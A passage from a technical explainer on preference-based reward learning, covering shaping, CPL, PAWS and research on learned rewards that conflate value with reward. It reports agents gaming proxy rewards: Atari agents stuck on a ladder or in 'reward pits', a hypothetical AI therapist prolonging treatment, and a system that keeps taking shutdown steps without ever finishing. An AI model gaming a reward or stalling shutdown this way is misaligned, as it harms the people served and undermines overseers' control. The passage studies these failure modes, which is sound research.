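Engineers often add bonuses to a reward to guide a learning system towards a distant goal, but these can backfire. With a bonus of 3 for every step to the right in the corridor, the walker would gain a net 1 each time it stepped right and back again, so it would never finish. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the standard analysis of bonuses that avoid this, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their method is the potential shaping of the previous section, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi(s)$ is called the potential of state $s$.

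Over a whole run, these additions cancel like the state values in the formula for regret:

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of the terminal state is zero, so only the potential of the first state remains. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

Ng, Harada and Russell singled out one potential as especially useful, namely the optimal value. With $\Phi=V^{*}$, the shaped reward is

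$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{*}(s')-V^{*}(s)$$

The average of the first two terms over the possible next states is $Q^{*}(s,a)$, so the average shaped reward is the optimal advantage, $Q^{*}(s,a)-V^{*}(s)$. When outcomes are random, a single shaped reward also includes the luck of that step, which the advantage leaves out. A learner that mistakes advantage for reward therefore shapes the reward by accident. The table shows this for three steps in the corridor.

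| Step | True reward | Change in optimal value | Sum | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left from cell 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Left from cell 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Whole walks also keep their correct order. A direct walk from cell 2 to the goal has a return of −3, and a walk that first steps back to cell 1 has a return of −5. With advantage as the reward, their returns are 0 and −2. Both rise by 3 because the optimal value of cell 2 is −3, so the direct walk's return is still 2 higher.

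A reward shaped in this way is easy to learn from. The advantage immediately penalises a walker by 2 for stepping left, whereas the true reward gives no sign of the mistake because every step carries the same penalty. Knox and colleagues measured the benefit on 100 random grids like those in the previous section. They learned an advantage function for each grid from 100,000 noiseless answers, then trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values by trial and error. The agents improved faster with the learned advantage as their reward than with the true reward. The comparison somewhat favours the advantage, because the researchers had tuned Q-learning on ten of the learned functions.

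### When the best action does not score zero

A real learner only estimates the advantage, but the proof above requires the best action in every state to score exactly 0. Comparing clips of equal length does not enforce this, because adding the same number to every step's score leaves the answers unchanged. The table shows the effect of such a shift in the corridor when an agent treats the scores as undiscounted rewards.

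| Shift | Step right | Step left | One step right and back | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −3 | Walks to the goal |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Walks to the goal |
| +0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Walks to the goal |
| +1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | Paces back and forth forever |

All four rows fit the raters' answers equally well, and a step right scores higher than a step left in all four. The agent in the last row fails only because it adds up the scores, which gives pacing back and forth a higher total than reaching the goal.

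Learned scores that are all too low can do similar damage in a task that should continue. In the corridor with a reward of +1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, stepping into the goal has an advantage of −9 and every other step has an advantage of 0. If the learned scores are all too low by 2, walking forever is worth −20 and stepping into the goal is worth −11, so the agent ends the task.

In practice, errors vary from state to state, so a single shift does not describe them. Knox and colleagues therefore look at loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. In a deterministic task without discounting, an agent that maximises the learned scores will never finish if some loop has a positive total, because repeating that loop raises its score without limit. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish, because going on forever would lower its score without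 limit.

This lets us predict when mistaking advantage for reward matters. We can compare the reward-maximising agent with a greedy agent, which takes the highest-scoring action in each state without adding up scores over time. In tasks that ought to end, a positive loop should make the reward-maximising agent do worse than the greedy one. The same loop should help the reward-maximising agent in tasks that ought to continue, because it keeps the agent from finishing by mistake. Negative loops should have the opposite effects.

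Knox and colleagues tested the prediction on 90 grids of three to ten cells. The best policy ends the task on 60 of them and never does on the other 30. They learned scores from 10, 100 or 1,000 answers, using segments of one or two steps and noisy or noiseless raters, for a total of 1,080 runs. The two agents did equally well in 1,005 runs. Their performance differed in the remaining 75, and in 73 of those the difference was in the predicted direction. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

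The prediction seems to have come from studying the same 90 grids, so it still needs a test on new ones. It follows directly from the arithmetic of loops, though, so failure would be surprising. An engineer may find it more useful that the mistake made no difference in 93 per cent of the runs (1,005). But Knox and colleagues could not say what makes the loops in a learned function positive or negative. An engineer can look for positive loops after the function is learned, at least in a small task, but cannot tell in advance which way the bias will go.

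### Extending clips past the end

One repair is to subtract the best score in each state from all the scores in that state, so that the best action always scores 0. When Knox and colleagues did this on 90 small grids, the two agents performed identically. They still advise against it, because it is only safe if the raters judged by regret. If the raters in the corridor had judged by partial return, the learned score would be −1 for every step. The subtraction would turn every score into 0, and the walker would have no reason to move.

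They prefer a remedy that works for either kind of rater, which is to treat the terminal state as an *absorbing state* that the agent can enter but never leave. After the task ends, the agent keeps taking empty steps there, and the learner fixes the score of each empty step at 0. Some clips then run past the end of the task.

Two three-step clips show how this helps. In one, the walker steps from cell 4 into the goal and then takes two empty steps. In the other, it walks from cell 1 to cell 4. If the learned score of a step right is $c$, the first clip totals $c$ and the second $3c$. A rater who judges by regret finds no mistake in either clip and rates them equal, which fits only if $c=3c$, so $c=0$. A rater who judges by partial return compares −1 with −3 and prefers the first clip 88 per cent of the time. This fits only if $c-3c=2$, which gives $c=-1$, the true reward.

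On 30 random grids, policies trained on the learned scores did poorly without the empty steps and much better with them. The empty steps moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, especially when there were more answers, but not always all the way. The total score around some loops can therefore still have the wrong sign, and Knox and colleagues describe the remaining bias towards or against finishing as arbitrary. They conclude that assuming partial return works in tasks of varying length only if the empty steps are added to the data, which few people do. They suspect this is partly why researchers so often force every run of a task to the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

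(Two labels in the paper appear to be the wrong way round. Its table of predictions about loops and one caption about the empty steps each name the other agent from the one that the accompanying text describes. The account here follows the text.)

All of these tests used synthetic preferences. A program computed the exact optimal advantage and answered as a perfect judge of regret would, so the tests show what a learner learns from such answers but not how well it handles human ones. The closest human evidence is the second stage of the delivery study, where trips that ended early gave the learner similar information about finishing, but the raters in that study only partly followed regret. A learner trained on answers like theirs no longer learns pure advantage, and what it learns can include some of the value of the last state, as the next section discusses.

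### Acting on the advantage

The agent used for comparison above is also the simplest way to avoid the whole problem. If $g$ is an estimate of the optimal advantage, there is no need to train a policy on it as a reward. The agent can act greedily, which means taking the action with the highest score:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\hat A^{*}(s,a)$$

The loss is the usual one, with $g$ renamed $\hat A^{*}$. The greedy agent takes the action with the highest $\hat A^{*}$ in each state, so it needs no reinforcement learning. A shift raises $\hat A^{*}$ by the same amount for every action in a state, so it doesn't change the agent's choices. In the corridor, the agent walks straight to the goal in all four rows of the table of shifts. In the comparison on 100 grids, it beat every agent that had to learn by trial and error, including those that received the exact advantage as their reward.

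An agent that follows the greedy rule can't replan when the environment changes, because the advantage describes which actions are good in the environment the raters had in mind, not the goal behind them. The agent also has to find the highest-scoring action, which is easy with four directions on a grid but hard for a robot arm that can move each motor by any amount.

### Contrastive preference learning

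To avoid that search, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, learn the policy itself from the comparisons. Their method, CPL, uses a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable, with a number $\alpha$ setting the size of the bonus. In that setting, the best policy takes every action with some probability, and takes better actions more often. The optimal advantage then has a simple form:

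$$A^{*}(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^{*}(a\,|\,s)$$

An action that the best policy takes almost every time has an advantage close to zero, and one that it hardly ever takes has a very negative advantage. Hejna and colleagues substitute the right-hand side for the advantage in the regret model. For pairs in which a rater preferred $\sigma^{+}$ to $\sigma^{-}$, the loss becomes

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{i}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\left(\sum_{\sigma_i^{+}}\gamma^{t}\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\,-\,\sum_{\sigma_i^{-}}\gamma^{t}\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\right)}}$$

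Reducing this loss makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones. The method learns only the policy, so it uses no reward function and no trial and error.

For example, a rater who judges by regret prefers walk A from earlier (two steps right) to walk B (two steps left) 98 per cent of the time. Suppose the policy steps right with the same probability $p$ in every cell, with $\alpha=1$ and no discounting. The loss is lowest when $2\log p-2\log(1-p)=4$, so $p$ is about 0.88. With $\alpha=0.5$, the same preferences would give a $p$ of about 0.98.

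Shifts are not a problem for CPL either, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must sum to 1, and adding a constant to their logarithms would break this. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy given unlimited answers from a rater who follows the regret model. They also prove that, with any amount of data, it learns the optimal advantage for *some* reward function. This second guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because in this setting every policy is optimal for a reward function equal to its own log-probabilities.

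With limited data, many policies fit the answers equally well, and some of them favour actions that appear in no segment. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the sum for the rejected segment by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The loss then falls when the policy makes the recorded actions more likely in both segments, which keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data.

They tested CPL on six tasks for a simulated robot arm from a benchmark called MetaWorld, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. The clips were 64 steps long and came from policies that succeeded about half the time. A fully trained expert policy was used to estimate regret, and those estimates determined which clip was labelled better. The most relevant rival method, P-IQL, fits scores to the same labels, treats the scores as rewards and trains a policy on them without collecting new data. When raters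 judge by regret, P-IQL makes the mistake that Knox and colleagues studied, so the comparison repeats their grid experiment on a larger scale.

With 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 clips, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policy received exact positions. When it received camera images instead, CPL and P-IQL did about equally well on most tasks. CPL gained more from having every possible pair compared, and then led on four of the six tasks from images and tied on a fifth. But 2,500 clips make about 3.1 million pairs, which only a program could label. CPL's advantage in computation is clearer. With images, it trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and its networks had less than a quarter as many parameters.

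Hejna and colleagues also compared CPL with Preference Transformer, using human answers that Kim and colleagues had collected for two simulated walking robots. Preference Transformer is built on Kim and colleagues' rival model, in which people add up rewards that can depend on earlier events. Higher scores are better.

| Robot and data | Human answers | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
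| Walker, including expert behaviour | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, mixed behaviour from training | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, including expert behaviour | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, mixed behaviour from training | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

These results do not favour either view of how people judge. Hejna and colleagues suspect that CPL did badly in the second row because a single person had labelled those clips by rules fixed in advance. They had also adapted the method to such small samples by first training a separate model to predict the human answers, then training CPL on a much larger set of predicted answers.

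Later work has kept the central substitution. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives a version for agents that are penalized for straying from a reference policy. Direct preference optimization, a common way to train language models, is the special case of CPL in which both segments are one step long and start from the same state.

### Keeping segments whole

The methods so far share a weakness that is hard to see in the corridor example. A rater's answer gives information about a segment's total, but not about how that total divides among its steps. In a corridor with ten possible steps, comparisons of overlapping clips soon settle the division. With 64-step clips of a robot arm and a few hundred answers, many divisions fit equally well. The loss depends only on the totals, so it can be low even when the values for individual steps, which the policy learns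 from, are wrong.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, which they presented at a machine learning conference this year, propose to use only the totals. Their method first fits an advantage function to the answers with the usual cross-entropy loss, averaged over the pairs. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded behaviour, but gives more weight to better segments. With $\hat A(\sigma)$ for the sum of the estimated advantages in a segment, the policy maximises

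$$\sum_{\sigma}\;e^{\hat A(\sigma)/\lambda}\sum_{(s_t,a_t)\in\sigma}\log\pi(a_t\,|\,s_t)$$

Every step in a segment gets the same weight. Unlike the $\lambda$ in CPL, this $\lambda$ controls how selective the training is. A small value concentrates the weight on a few excellent segments, and a large one spreads it almost evenly. Taranovic and colleagues set $\lambda$ indirectly by choosing roughly what share of the segments should count, 10 per cent for the robot arm and 30 per cent for walking robots. A shift is harmless here too, because it multiplies the weights of all segments of the same length by the same factor.

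Walks A, B and C from the corridor have regrets of 0, 4 and 2. With exact advantages and $\lambda=1$, their weights are 1, 0.02 and 0.14. At cell 3, the data contain a step right from C and a step left from B, and the trained policy goes right 88 per cent of the time. At cell 4, the only recorded action is the mistaken step left at the start of C, so the policy copies it, however low its weight. PAWS can favour only actions that appear in its data. A good step also loses weight if it shares a segment with a bad one, as Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge.

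They tested PAWS on ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld. For each task, the clips came from four policies that ranged from poor to expert, and the preference labels came from the best policy's log-probabilities. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the recorded behaviour | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| CPL | 42.9 | 67.6 |
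| P-IQL, with advantage as the reward | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| PAWS | 51.6 | 78.2 |
| The same advantage function, weighting each step separately | 44 | 63 |

(The last two rows use a transformer network to estimate the advantage. A simpler network gave PAWS nearly identical averages.)

The last row supports Taranovic and colleagues' explanation. With the same kind of advantage function, weighting single steps instead of whole segments lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points at 500 comparisons. When they kept the trained function and shortened only the segments used to train the policy, the success rate fell from 78.2 per cent with 64-step segments to 64.3 per cent with 8-step segments.

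CPL's result is more surprising, because it did worse than P-IQL, which treats advantage as a reward, even though the artificial rater followed the model that CPL assumes. With 50 comparisons, CPL did worse than plain imitation. A version of CPL with a penalty for straying from a reference policy, related to a 2025 method by Cho and colleagues, did no better. This fits the earlier results of Hejna and colleagues, where CPL's clearest lead came with far more comparisons. Knowing what the learned numbers mean seems to help less than one might hope when there are too few comparisons to estimate them well.

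PAWS's lead may also depend on the data. Its clips came from policies of consistent skill, so a clip that started well usually continued well, and it made sense to weight all its steps equally. Taranovic and colleagues describe the data Hejna and colleagues used as expert behaviour with random noise in the actions, and accept that weighting single steps would probably work better on such data. On four walking tasks, the better of PAWS's two versions came first with both 50 and 500 comparisons, sometimes by a small margin. The runs on these tasks all had the same length, so they could not show any bias towards or against finishing.

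Taranovic and colleagues also collected answers from ten people, who each compared 50 pairs of clips on two of the robot-arm tasks. The table shows success rates for policies that were each trained on one person's answers.

| Method | Pressing a button | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the recorded behaviour | 44.7 | 73.6 |
| CPL | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| P-IQL, with advantage as the reward | 53.2 | 64.0 |
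| Preference Transformer | 55.2 | 76.9 |
| PAWS, transformer | 57.2 | 82.2 |
| PAWS, simpler network | 56.2 | 86.0 |

On the door task, the simpler version of PAWS clearly outperformed most of the other methods, even after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. On the button task, its lead over Preference Transformer was well within the margin of error. Neither result shows that the ten people judged by regret, because PAWS only needs scores that rank the segments roughly as people do. A sum of rewards might have worked just as well.

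## When value is learned and used as reward

An exact advantage is safe to use as a reward because it subtracts the value of the state where the step began. The raters in the delivery study subtracted only about half of that value. A learner that treats answers like theirs as sums of rewards will therefore assign reward to some states only because good things tend to follow them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, July 2025) argues that even a small error of this kind can ruin an agent's behaviour.

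### Means and ends

The paper begins with an example in which an AI assistant learns what Alice likes by watching her choices. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. Her choice is the same in both cases, but the assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

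If Alice eats vegetables because she enjoys them, eating them is a *terminal goal*, something she wants for its own sake. If she eats them for her health, it is an *instrumental goal*, a means to something else. (Terminal goals are unrelated to the terminal states in earlier sections, and reaching a terminal goal need not end the task.) Reward should express only terminal goals. Value also covers instrumental goals, because it includes the later reward that a state leads to. A learned reward function *conflates* the two kinds of goal if it rewards states that are only steps towards something good.

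To measure conflation, the three researchers use tasks that never end and judge a policy by its average reward per step. Total reward would be infinite in such a task, so they define a state's value as the total reward, from that state onward, in excess of the best possible average $r_{*}$:

$$V^{*}(s)=\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big(r(s_t)-r_{*}\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

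A learned reward $\hat r$, also called a proxy, has a *degree of conflation* $\beta$ if, for some positive number $c$ and some number $k$,

$$c\,\hat r(s)+k=(1-\beta)\,r(s)+\beta\,V^{*}(s)$$

The degree is above 0 and at most 1. At 1, the proxy is simply the value function. The constants $c$ and $k$ are there because rescaling or shifting all the rewards doesn't change which policy has the best average. (A shift could matter in the corridor, but only because that task can end.)

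### Three states

The paper's main example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The reward is 0 in the *common state*, −1 at the *instrumental goal* and a large number $M$ at the *terminal goal*. From the common state, "move" leads to the instrumental goal with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. From the instrumental goal, "move" always leads to the terminal goal. "Stay" keeps the agent in place in both of these states. From the terminal goal, either action returns the agent to the common state.

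A farmer's year is a little like this. The farmer waits through a long winter, pays to sow, sells the harvest, and then has to wait for the next spring.

Suppose $M$ is 20 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one at each goal. The cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19, an average of about 0.19 per step. Always moving is the best possible policy. The worst is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, for an average of −1 per step.

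Suppose that a proxy gives +1 at the instrumental goal and matches the true reward everywhere else. A full cycle earns 21 under this proxy, or about 0.21 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there, like the farmer sowing all year and never harvesting. This is the worst policy available under the true reward.

This proxy is close to one that conflates reward with value by 10 per cent. With the common state's value set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.63 and the terminal goal 19.81. The table shows proxies that mix these values with the true rewards. The common state gives a reward of 0 in every row.

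| Degree of conflation | Proxy reward at the instrumental goal | Proxy reward at the terminal goal | Proxy average, cycling | Proxy average, staying at the instrumental goal | True average of the policy the agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 | 0.19 |
| 5% | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 | −1 |
| 100% | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.38 | 18.63 | −1 |

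The agent's behaviour stays perfect until the conflation reaches about 6 per cent, then abruptly becomes as bad as possible. The paper explains this with geometry. In the long run, every policy divides its time among the three states, and the possible divisions form a triangle. One corner is waiting in the common state forever, another is staying at the instrumental goal, and the third is the cycle, which spends 98 per cent of its time waiting. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of the three rewards, which is always highest at a corner. As the proxy changes, the best corner can switch suddenly from the cycle to the instrumental goal.

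The first theorem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* generalises the result to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that maximises a proxy with at least that degree of conflation has a true average of −1. The proof guarantees this when $\epsilon$ is below a third of the minimum degree and $M$ is above 9 divided by the square of the minimum degree. For a minimum of 10 per cent, the proof requires an $M$ above 900, although the table shows that 20 can be enough. When $M$ is large and $\epsilon$ is small, the tipping point is roughly $1/M+\epsilon$.

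### Why advantage doesn't cause this

Both advantage and value contain a forecast, so it may seem odd that only one of them causes the problem. In a task judged by its average reward, the optimal advantage is

$$A^{*}(s,a)=r(s)-r_{*}+\mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}(s')\big]-V^{*}(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An agent that goes round a loop gains the value of each state when it enters and loses it again when it leaves. The value terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and what remains is the loop's true reward minus what the best policy would have earned in the same time. A proxy that pays value has nothing to subtract, so the agent collects the value of a state again at every step it spends there.

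The shortest loop in the example is a single step of staying at the instrumental goal. The table shows the average reward per step for three policies.

| Policy | True reward | Advantage as the reward | Value as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 0.19 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Waiting in the common state | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Staying at the instrumental goal | −1 | −1.19 | 18.63 |

The advantage column is 0.19 lower than the true column in every row, so the policies keep their order. With value as the reward, the worst policy ranks first by a wide margin. Only an exact advantage is guaranteed to preserve the order, because the errors in an estimated one may not cancel around a loop. Such errors produced the positive loops in the last section.

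### How a learner comes to learn value

The second theorem describes how raters' answers can produce such a proxy. It assumes that the rater judges by bootstrapped return, the score that Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024, while the learner assumes the rater judges by partial return. The rater must compare single transitions from the same starting state, the pairs must link all the states, directly or through a chain, and the learned reward can depend only on the state, not the action. With unlimited answers, the learned reward is then the value function plus a constant.

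The proof is short. Suppose that two clips start in $s_0$, and that one leads to $s_1$ and the other to $s_1'$. The rater scores them $r(s_0)+V(s_1)$ and $r(s_0)+V(s_1')$. The first term is the same in both, so only the difference in value affects the choice. The learner scores them $\hat r(s_0)+\hat r(s_1)$ and $\hat r(s_0)+\hat r(s_1')$, where the first term cancels too. To fit the answers, the learner needs

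$$\hat r(s_1)-\hat r(s_1')=V(s_1)-V(s_1')$$

and a chain of such pairs fixes the difference between any two states.

(The proof counts the last state of a clip in the learner's sum, although the paper's general formula for partial return stops one state earlier. If the learner also stopped there, both clips would have the same sum and the answers would teach it nothing. A network that scores every frame of a clip does count the last one.)

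The rater in the three-state example gives sensible answers. Staying at the instrumental goal scores 17.63 and moving on scores 18.81, so the rater prefers moving on 77 per cent of the time. The learner correctly infers that the terminal goal is the better place to be. An agent that headed for the better of the two states would also move on. This agent stays only because it adds up the learned scores over time, and the terminal goal comes with a hundred steps of waiting.

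According to the third theorem, an agent trained on such answers always learns the worst policy in this example if $M$ exceeds $(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, any $M$ above about 1.01 is enough. Complete conflation therefore leads to the worst policy even when the goal is worth barely more than the reward lost in reaching it.

The learner ends up with value because it can't give different scores to different actions, not because the rater judges by bootstrapped return instead of regret. These clips share a starting state, so in a task without chance the two kinds of rater would give the same answers. The rater's measure matters when the learner can score actions and the clips start in different states. If each clip is a single step, a rater who judges by regret then teaches the learner the advantage, while one who judges by bootstrapped return teaches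 it the action value, which builds up around a loop much as value does.

The raters in the delivery study were between these two. With their fitted weights, a clip that starts and ends in the same state gets credit for 0.41 of that state's value (0.94 for the end minus 0.53 for the start). Such a rater gives one step of staying at the instrumental goal a score of −1 plus 0.41 times 18.63, or about 6.6, and one step of waiting in the common state a score of 0. If the learner treats these scores as rewards, a full cycle averages only about 0.3 per step, so the agent stays at the instrumental goal even though the raters subtract about half of the starting value.

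Longer clips should help, because a clip has only one last state, however many rewards it contains. For example, 25 steps of staying at the instrumental goal have a bootstrapped return of −25 plus 18.63, or about −6.4, which is worse than 25 steps of waiting. A learner that had only this comparison would give the instrumental goal a lower reward than the common state, and the agent would have no reason to stay. The paper says that longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value and still lead to severe misalignment, but it offers no proof. This rough calculation suggests that the outcome depends on the size of $M$. If $M$ were 1,000, the same clip would score about 954, or 38 per step, and the agent would again get stuck at the instrumental goal.

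### Stuck on a ladder

For evidence from larger tasks, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* turns to Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, an agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, when it should have jumped up and caught him. (Sometimes it did jump and missed. The paper treats a reward for nearly catching the suspect as a separate problem.)

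The agents come from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine games using recordings of an expert player and comparisons of 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. The reward network took only the screen as input, not the agent's action, and added up its scores for all the frames in a clip. Normally, new comparisons kept arriving while the agent learned. As a test, the researchers also froze the finished reward network from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three games (*Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*), the network's reward went up while the game score collapsed.

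The ladder fits the three-state example well because the agent can easily stay on the top rung indefinitely, while the reward beyond it is hard to collect repeatedly. The paper says that the game ends once the player completes the level, so the agent can never return to the goal. But Ibarz and colleagues ran the games as one continuous episode, so the agent could probably have earned the reward again after a long detour, which fits the example even better.

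But these agents are weak evidence that *raters* cause conflation. The frozen networks came from the best of several runs, and only one run used human raters, so a program apparently made the comparisons. That program preferred the clip with the higher game score and made no forecasts. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing instead. If a preferred clip ends with the player picking up the key, the network can fit the preference by rewarding any of the clip's frames, including those on the ladder. The forecast then comes from the network, as it seems to have done with the robots' reward networks in 2017.

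Van Roy's course notes *Reward Learning* (2025) use the ladder to illustrate what happens when people's choices express anticipated reward. The notes attribute the comparisons to humans and the experiment to Christiano and colleagues. Both attributions seem mistaken, since *Montezuma's Revenge* was not among the seven games in the 2017 study.

The runs with human raters in the 2018 experiment support the argument better, although the paper doesn't discuss them. The raters were contractors told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they still tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues had hoped that this preference would encourage exploration, but it created what they call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same useless behaviour. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the raters cared more about hitting the ball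 than about scoring, and the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit. The agent gave up some of the winning to get more hits, even though hitting the ball is a means to winning.

Human forecasts didn't always make results worse. In *Beamrider*, human answers worked better than the program's, probably because the raters had rewarded useful intermediate steps. Human raters also mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of the pairs, which explains some of the poor results. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where even this error rate did serious damage, the raters also punished deaths that the game score ignores, which made the agent passive.

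Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward only when the feedback was frozen. With fresh comparisons, an agent that sits on a ladder soon appears in new clips and loses comparisons because of its low score. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in 2017, when a *Pong* agent with no new feedback sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

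It is less certain that fresh feedback would also correct a human rater's forecasts. The second theorem already assumes unlimited comparisons of every kind of transition, including those in which the agent stays put, so more of these comparisons would not help. Clips long enough to show the agent making no progress probably would help, at least with raters who notice.

### Therapy and shutdown

The paper's other two cases are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often expose a patient to a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as hand washing, and ask them to resist it for a minute, then for longer periods over time. A reward function learned from comparisons of therapists' transcripts would probably reward each short success, because it is a step towards a cure. But a cured patient stops coming, which ends the rewards, so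 the AI could get more reward by asking for one-minute successes forever.

This depends on what happens after the cure. If a new patient immediately replaced the old one, the AI would lose very little by curing people. The three researchers also accept that a company would notice and fix this particular fault. They worry that the AI would then settle on another intermediate step, which would need its own fix.

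In the other case, someone wants an AI system to shut down. Steps towards shutting down have a high value, so if value is used as reward, the system will be rewarded for taking them. It can't collect any more reward once it is off, so it has a reason to keep taking such steps without ever finishing. The more familiar worry is that a system will avoid being switched off because it needs to be running to achieve some other goal. Here, staying on would be part of what the system is rewarded for.

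### How special the example is

The paper names two properties that make a task vulnerable: it has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and high-value, low-reward states that the agent can visit as often as it likes. The three-state example has both properties in an extreme form, and it becomes less vulnerable when the wait is shorter. The table shows how much conflation it takes to make the agent stay at the instrumental goal, with $M$ still at 20.

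| Chance per step of leaving the common state | Average length of a cycle | Degree of conflation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 102 steps | 6% |
| 0.1 | 12 steps | 17% |
| 0.5 | 4 steps | 63% |

Whether conflation is "slight" also depends on the units. Reward belongs to a single step, while value sums all future reward, so when a lot is at stake, even a few per cent of a state's value can outweigh the negative reward for being there. In the example, 6 per cent is enough to turn a reward of −1 into a small positive one. A low degree of conflation therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned reward is safe or nearly right.

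The first and third theorems apply only to this example, and the three researchers leave a general version to future work. They also say their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They still expect anticipation to strongly influence what learners acquire. This seems plausible given the human evidence, but the theorems don't cover a looser mixture.

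Engineers have long seen the same failure with rewards they wrote by hand. The paper cites a simulated cyclist from 1998 that was rewarded for getting closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles around it. The paper adds an account of when this kind of mistake is most dangerous and of how it can arise even when nobody wrote it into the reward.

The paper appeared in the proceedings of a major AI conference in 2026, but nobody seems to have published an independent reply or experimental test by October of that year. Van Roy's course notes restate the argument without testing it. Nobody seems to have trained agents on human comparisons in a task with the two risky properties, varied the length of the clips and checked whether the agents get stuck.

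In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same team (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a broader claim about imperfect rewards for outcomes, whatever caused the imperfection. They concede that most published examples of agents exploiting a faulty reward are benign, but prove that, under certain conditions, an agent capable enough to maximise such a reward will do far worse than one that acts at random. The three-state example shows the same effect. An agent that chose between "move" and "stay" by tossing a coin would average about 0.09 in true reward per step, a little under half of the best possible average, whereas the agent that maximises the proxy averages −1.

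## Separating the rater's goals from the rater's expectations

Although the forecasts in the three-state example were accurate, treating them as rewards ruined the agent's behaviour. Raters also make inaccurate forecasts, which can give a machine a goal that nobody has. As a remedy, Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024 learning the reward and the forecast as two separate functions, then discarding the forecast.

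### A false belief learned as a goal

In the treasure grid described earlier, suppose the rater wrongly believes that a robot stepping off the left edge reappears on the right, next to the treasure. In reality, the robot stays where it was.

This rater approves when a robot at the left edge steps left. Suppose the learner knows how the grid really works, and assumes that the rater knows it too and judges by regret. The learner then infers that the step earns a large reward, because only that could make it a good step. As a result, the robot ends up pushing against a wall, even though the rater wanted the treasure.

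The corridor example shows how much a rater's judgements still reflect the goal when the rater's expectations are wrong. Suppose again that the rater thinks a step left from cell 0 leads to the goal. To this rater, cells 0 to 4 are worth −1, −2, −3, −2 and −1. The table compares the advantages this rater would assign with the true ones.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step left, according to the rater | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
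| Step right, according to the rater | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step left, in truth | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Step right, in truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

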